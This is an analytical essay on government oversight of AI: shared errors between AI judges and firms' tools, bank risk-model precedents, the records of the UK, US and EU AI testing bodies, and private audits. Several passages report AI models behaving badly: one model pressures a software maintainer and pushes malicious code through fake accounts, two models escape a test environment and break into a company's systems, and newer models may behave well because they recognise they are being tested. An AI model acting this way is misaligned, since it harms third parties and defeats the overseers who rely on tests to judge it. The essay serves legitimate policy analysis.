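If a bank writes a document with a language model and its supervisor assesses the document with a similar model, the assessment could be too generous. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had 39 models write free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

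The researchers also put the questions to the models as multiple choice, which gave them each model's true accuracy and a way to measure how similar it was to each judge. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

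Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of this is legitimate, since an accurate judge will resemble an accurate model. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, marks and similarity still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

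Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They caution that none of this establishes a cause. That would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

Kim and colleagues also found that their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. If a regulator uses an older model to grade whether a new one can solve weapons chemistry problems, the older model will mark some correct solutions as failures, and the new model will look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

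### Why a better shared tool can make things worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that something unexpected will make the algorithm fail everywhere at once, as one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

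In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to take the second name on the shared list. If both use recruiters, the second firm ranks the candidates independently, which may correct the first firm's mistake.

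For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each firm's recruiters rank the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise put them in a random order. The average total value of the two hires is 12.71. An algorithm that ranks the candidates correctly 53% of the time is better for each firm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and the average total value falls to 12.65.

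Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists whenever two conditions hold. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, each list's top name must still be better on average than its second name. The firm choosing second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is only about half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Individuals can still fare badly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked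 them independently and at random.

A bank and its supervisor don't compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But an independent second opinion can still be more useful to a supervisor than a more accurate tool that repeats the first opinion. Suppose a firm's check misses 10% of problems and its regulator is choosing between two products. The first also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the firm's, so the firm and regulator would both miss 5.5% of problems. The second misses 20%, but the correlation is only 0.1, so both would miss 3.2%. If the regulator compared the products on accuracy alone, it would choose the first and let more problems through.

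### German banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors have relied on the industry's models before. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default in the next year. Banks needed more capital when the estimate was higher. Supervisors had to approve each model and often delayed approval until they had more data, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

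*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same company would default. Supervisors approved the banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so one bank's estimate could already determine how much capital it had to hold against its loan while another bank's estimate didn't yet. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a loan to a typical company by 12.5% to 17.5%.

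The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If actual default rates had determined the requirements, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck in the financial crisis doesn't explain it.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were risky. The understatement was also larger at banks short of capital. Yet staff may not have altered the numbers directly, because the estimates for existing loans didn't suddenly fall when those loans moved to the new system, and the understatement was worst for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence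 it.

This is a precedent for relying on a firm's model, but the shared error was not innocent. The official figures were wrong because the banks gained from low estimates, and they would still have been wrong if the software had come from a different supplier. An AI developer would have a similar incentive if its own estimate of a model's danger decided which safety rules applied. Approving the developer's method in advance might then offer little protection, even if the regulator's experts examined it carefully.

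The evidence that exposed the problem came from the German central bank, which held data on loans from many banks to the same companies. Degryse and colleagues compared banks in the same way in Brazil. In both countries, supervisors could compare different banks' risk estimates for the same company without building a better risk model of their own.

### What independence costs

Buying from a different supplier may do little to keep a regulator from sharing a firm's errors, though it is the simplest precaution. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on whether claims were true. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the correlation of errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted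 was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an agency would learn much more from testing the two tools together than from knowing whether their suppliers differ.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, would let an AI regulator avoid renting a model from a company it oversees. Their errors may also differ from those of commercial models. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of small open-weight models appeared largely independent of those of top commercial ones, with a correlation of 0.07.

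The small models were wrong about a third of the time, though. Rough averages from the study, put into the formula, suggest that two top models would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases, and a top model and a small one on about 3.6%. The mixed pair would let fewer errors through, but it would disagree on about 35 of every 100 cases, compared with six for the two top models, and somebody would have to resolve each disagreement. Letting the models vote doesn't solve this. Adding the five small models to all six commercial ones that Hossain and colleagues tested roughly doubled the number of independent votes, but the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

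Larger open-weight models are more accurate but may be less independent. Kohli's panel of nine models included several, one of which was the most accurate model on the main dataset, yet the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The small models were independent probably because they were weaker, not because they were open.

Control is a better reason to use open-weight models. An agency can run one on its own machines, keep the same version for years and examine its internal activity. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when the researchers read their written answers, but 9.1% when they used probes of the models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent. To get this benefit, the agency needs suitable computers, engineers who can build probes and a supply of examples with known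 answers.

Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to estimate how far models' errors overlapped and to choose a way of combining their votes. Regulators may already have such examples in their files of completed inspections and court cases. Before signing a contract for a new tool, an agency could use its own cases to compare the tool with the ones firms commonly use. But old cases cover only problems that somebody found, so the agency would also need random inspections, which take staff away from firms it has reason to suspect.

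Adding a human reviewer brings more independence than adding another model. By Kohli's measure, human readers supplied four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models together supplied just over two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the study defined the correct answer as the one most human readers gave, so it would count a misreading shared by most of them as correct. Reviewers may also lose much of their independence if they see a model's verdict before forming their own.

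Sending reviewers only the cases on which two tools disagree would save time but miss the errors that the tools share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all the evaluators changes their average score without causing disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one.

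Reviewers therefore also need to look at cases that both tools cleared, which is slow. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 filings, of which 1,000 contain a problem, and both tools miss 55 of those, as in the earlier example. If the tools raise no false alarms, they both clear 9,055 filings. A reviewer who read 500 of these at random would expect to find about three with a problem.

Software can narrow the search for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted, with those most likely to be false at the top. Among the top tenth, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The detector worked much less well on kinds of claims it hadn't seen in training.

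They also describe a check that needs no known answers. The user gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A regulator could do something similar with statements about a bank's accounts. But the check misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

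### Measuring shared error inside a regulator

Nobody appears to have measured how often a regulator's tools and a firm's tools miss the same problems. The experiments with language models are a poor substitute. Much supervisory software, such as Brazil's early-warning system, applies fixed rules or older statistical methods, so its errors may have little in common with those of a bank's chatbot. But if one vendor sells the same product to the regulator and the firm, their errors could be more correlated than in the experiments.

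Ordinary records can't show whether regulators and firms share the same errors, because they leave out the problems that both miss. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the records would show 855 problems that both checks caught, 45 that only the firm caught and 45 that only the regulator caught. An analyst who assumed that the errors were independent would estimate the number missed by both as 45 × 45 / 855, or about two. The true number is 55. If the errors were independent, the same method would correctly give ten (90 × 90 / 810). The more errors the two tools share, the fewer problems an agency using this method will think it has missed.

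A regulator could measure shared errors directly by preparing several hundred realistic records, hiding a known violation in some of them, and running them through its own tool and those of the firms it supervises. It could then calculate how closely the violations its tool missed matched those the firms' tools missed. The agency would need the legal power to make firms take part, and staff experienced enough to invent violations that resemble real ones. It would also have to mix the planted records with ordinary ones so that a firm couldn't detect the test, as the software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

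## The record of government bodies that test AI models

AI testing bodies are governments' most direct attempt to build their own technical capacity for overseeing AI developers. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one. By the end of 2026, these bodies had enough of a record to ask whether their experts had learned things the companies hadn't disclosed, and whether anyone had acted on the findings.

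The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tests advanced models, often before their release, but it is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. It describes itself as part of a government department that supports research. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding powers. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records.

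The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also only tests and advises. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently in autumn 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and neither the federal government nor the companies are legally required to follow its advice.

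The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is legally a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

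| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tests and advises | Tests and advises | Regulates |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of the UK institute's | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80–90 million | $10–15 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
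| Power over companies | None | None | Orders and fines |
| Public output | Reports on single models and on trends | No model assessments since June 2026 | Began enforcement with information requests |

The British funding figure is an estimate from two comparisons with CAISI's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year and puts the British budget at about eight times that. The British government has since announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

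Europe has the strongest powers but few people to use them. Its evaluation unit is smaller than the 45-person office that struggled to oversee Boeing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Most of the available information about the testers' backgrounds covers senior staff. Some of the best-known experts at both CAISI and the UK institute had worked at OpenAI, whose models the two bodies test. Paul Christiano, who became CAISI's head of AI safety, had led work there on making models follow human intentions. Jade Leung, the UK institute's longtime chief technology officer, had also worked there. The UK institute's interim director in 2025, by contrast, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Chris Fall, who ran CAISI for part of 2026, came from the Energy Department and MITRE,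 a research non-profit.

### What the tests found

Some of the best evidence that government testers learn something new comes from the system cards that developers usually release with new models, which describe each model's abilities, its known risks and the tests it went through. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. The companies have large safety teams, so the testers were evidently finding flaws that those teams had missed or hadn't fixed. But the companies choose which findings to publish, so readers can't tell what they left out.

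Transformer adds that these system cards list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, which makes the American testers look worse than they probably are. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that the company fixed them within one business day. According to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Most of the results are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much they uncovered.

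Other tests confirmed what a developer had already disclosed. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, which led several other governments to seek the institute's advice. Anthropic had already limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. The confirmation was still useful because a company can gain attention and customers by describing its product as dangerously powerful, and those governments had no other disinterested source.

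A public body can also compare companies that would never let one another test their unreleased models. A company that published such a comparison would have an obvious interest in the ranking. The UK institute's first trends report, based on two years of tests, found that safeguards were improving but that people could still get around them in every system the institute had tested. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that protection varied between companies.

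The UK institute ran one of the most revealing tests in July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. But the test's design gave the model access to the live internet, which exposed the maintainer to a risk he had not agreed to take.

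XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models did better. Better training might have made the models safer, or they might have behaved well because they recognised that they were in a test. The institute observed that newer models more often said they were being tested. If that explains the improvement, the models may behave worse outside tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. A government without its own testers would have heard only the explanation given by Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model.

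A body that runs risky experiments also needs oversight. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. The delay might only reflect a busy summer, but an agency that expects candour from companies should be able to answer its own parliament faster.

OpenAI, not a government tester, was the first to reveal the year's most serious known incident. In July, two of its models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog. METR, a non-profit,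 published the first independent audit findings in August.

The AI Office has a fair excuse, since its powers took effect only after the breach. The case also shows a limit on what even well-staffed testers can learn. They examine models that companies give them, usually shortly before release, but this breach happened during OpenAI's own evaluation. More engineers at a testing body wouldn't have helped unless the company had to report such events or let the engineers see its internal work.

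### Whether the findings changed decisions

The US government made two major decisions about AI models in the summer of 2026, and its own testers seem to have played little part in either. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing plans disclaims any licensing requirement.

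CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, yet Transformer describes it as only "peripherally involved" in both decisions. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gives the main roles to other officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Amazon contacted Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen talks with the company. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models with other governments.

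Some of this is how government normally works. Withdrawing a model that foreign customers use affects trade, diplomacy and national security, so elected leaders and their appointees should make that decision. Technical staff can explain what a model does, but they aren't necessarily the right people to decide whether a country should sell it. It is more troubling that a large company could take its concerns straight to a cabinet minister, while the office the government pays to assess models apparently had no established role in the decision.

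Neither article shows that CAISI's findings supported a different decision. CAISI's evaluation isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials followed the test results closely, ignored them or never read them. Both articles also rely partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's is an argument for a stronger CAISI. Still, they agree on who took the lead, which makes the basic picture fairly credible.

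In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Secrecy removes the protection against capture that regular publication can give, though it may sometimes be justified because a detailed account of a model's flaws can help attackers.

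OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. After the events of June, any developer would have reason to prefer one competent tester to a series of improvised decisions by cabinet members, and that may be OpenAI's motive. It may also prefer a friendly adviser to a regulator that can fine it. Either motive would explain the request, so the request is weak evidence of whether CAISI is captured.

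The UK institute has no more legal power than CAISI but appears to have more influence. Transformer reports that its work feeds into regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. Leung also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This is evidence that ministers listen, but not that a company delayed or changed a release because of them. The clearest effect of both bodies' work is that companies fix some of the flaws the testers find, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, perhaps because fixing a flaw before attackers find it is in their own interest. There is not yet evidence that voluntary testing can change a company's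 decision when the change would lose it money.

The AI Office could in principle force such a decision. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was prompt for a unit of 36 people, but requesting information is the easiest of its powers to use. Only a disputed case will show whether its staff can match a developer's engineers and lawyers.

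### People who moved between the companies and the government

Nobody has enough data on AI testers to repeat the statistical studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers. The evidence therefore consists of individual careers, most of which have more than one plausible explanation.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still completing the formalities of joining, but Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

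A government might reasonably hesitate to let someone who had just left Anthropic judge its models, especially as recruits to the SEC seem to have been more lenient towards their old firms' clients. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to that hostility. If so, the government rejected a qualified expert partly because of a political quarrel, which damages an agency's independence even though it is not capture by industry. A third possible explanation is disorganisation, since unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, according to Goldman.

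Fall replaced Burns and resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a department official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary from the start. In early November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. Any agency would find it hard to stand up to companies or the White House with so little continuity in its leadership.

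Christiano's move attracted more attention. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which oversees the company, and also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. He had worked at OpenAI in the 2010s, and in 2024 he left a body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the US government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he has left CAISI but remains a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department office, and that he will not take part in government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. His own announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), doesn't mention a government post or a recusal, so the information about both comes from press reports.

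Christiano's announcement suggests that industry has not won him over. He estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and asks the public to judge companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify. If he makes OpenAI more careful, he may do more good on its board than he could at an agency whose advice the government seldom used.

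Even so, the government has lost much of Christiano's time, and he is one of its few leading experts. If he remains an adviser, his recusal would leave CAISI without his help on one of the most important developers, and it might not cover OpenAI's competitors. If he advised on testing those competitors while on OpenAI's board, he could learn things about their unreleased models that they would rather keep from OpenAI. His move, however well meant, also shows the remaining testers that a government job can lead to a prestigious one in industry. De Chiara and Schwarz describe an industry norm of rewarding lenient regulators, which relies on visible examples like this, but there is no sign that Christiano was lenient.

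CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after President Trump took office in 2025 and later joined Anthropic to run a programme on beneficial uses of AI. Political appointees usually leave when the presidency changes party and then need other jobs. Goldman reports that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have worsened its relations with the Trump administration. If so, hiring former officials can reduce a company's influence as well as increase it.

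Former politicians and advisers have made similar moves. Sunak now advises Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him "the driving force" behind the 2023 AI summit and says he was responsible for many decisions affecting the technology sector. Anthropic also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, to its board, and hired Matt Clifford, who had chaired a British government research agency. A company has respectable reasons to want these people, since they understand government and many have long cared about AI safety, but they also know the officials who will decide how much to regulate it.

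The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who have gone to AI companies. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government and sees these moves as helping companies that want to "shore up their political power". Its definition of an AI company includes chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms with a prominent interest in AI, and its count covers officials from the whole executive branch.

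The tracker shows that AI companies have hired many people who may return to power under a Democratic president. It can't show what share of former officials joined AI companies, because the group searched only for those who did. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, so 100 people would equal about 2.5% of them, though the tracker isn't limited to political appointees. The group also accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed out some of the career officials. Few of the people on such a list will have tested a model, so it is better evidence of the industry's political connections than of AI testers' independence.

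### Access that someone else can withdraw

The UK institute depends on companies for the models it tests, and this arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review advanced models from then on.

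*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had checked them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. That is a reasonable aim, and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for unwelcome findings. But the institute, the best-funded government testing body in the world, had no way to insist on access, however good its engineers were.

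Britain regained access in October. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for it. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Such dependence could make testers timid, since a body that may lose its access has a reason to phrase its findings gently. In the one good example, though, the institute regained access and in the same month published its unflattering account of how Mythos 5 had behaved in the July test. This is only one case, and the incident would have been hard to keep quiet because it affected a real developer. Timidity would show up in tests the institute never ran, or in findings it gave to a company but left out of its reports, and outsiders can't count either.

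Money and tools can also create dependence. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits will let British scientists use systems that the lab might not otherwise be able to afford, and their face value probably exceeds the companies' cost of providing them. But the government will be receiving a large favour from two companies while its testers examine their models. In the same announcement, Narayan said that Britain could not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

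CAISI relies on industry for some of its tests. In October Scale AI, a company that sells testing services to governments and businesses, published 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI, covering knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were right about half the time, and the best were right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

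CAISI chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the capacity, which seems a sensible division of work for an agency with so little money. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This applies one of the lessons of the Volkswagen case, but the secrecy then depends on a company that also works for private clients. Oddly, the public could read Scale's results when CAISI itself had stopped publishing assessments of models.

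A legal right of access, which the EU has, would remove some of these problems. The United States has moved towards a more formal system with a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company that has read it knows what the government expects, but the public can't check whether either side is keeping to it.

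### Private experts as an alternative

Governments that struggle to hire and keep testers could instead supervise private experts who do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of a risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to reach the government's targets. Private regulators could also pay engineers far more than a civil service can.

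Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a public commission would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. If a private body behaved recklessly, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. Ball later advised the Trump White House and joined OpenAI in July 2026. Two leading proposals for private oversight, Clark's and Ball's, therefore come from people who have worked for the companies that private regulators would oversee, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

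Outside audits are a more limited version of the same idea. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first US state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards they will be checked against are settled.

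A company picks who will judge it in both the market that Hadfield and Clark describe and the audits under the Accord, just as European carmakers chose who would approve their diesel cars. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors that they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because governments also run tests, but the complaint fits the private ones. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

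Licensing can keep auditors honest only if the government catches lenient ones often enough. Suppose an auditor has ten clients that each pay $5 million a year, and one will leave if it gets a critical report. A lenient report keeps that $5 million, but if the government finds out and revokes the licence, the auditor loses all $50 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of being caught is above 10%. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor might have just two clients. It would then risk $10 million to keep $5 million, and leniency would pay unless the chance of being caught was above 50%.

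A government would have to repeat many audits to catch half of the lenient ones, and it would need staff who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Private expertise can reduce the number of engineers a government needs, as delegation did in aviation, but it can't reduce it very far because there are few AI developers.

Private auditors would also come from the same small group of people as the government's testers. METR, which audited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, began as part of an organisation that Christiano founded, and it published its findings the month before he joined OpenAI's board. There is no sign that any of this was improper. So few people can do this work that any thorough search for auditors will turn up former colleagues, and rules that barred all such ties might leave no one to hire.

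A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would combine private audits with public capacity. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST, and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit developers. Its sponsors have not introduced it. The draft also has a large gap, because developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.
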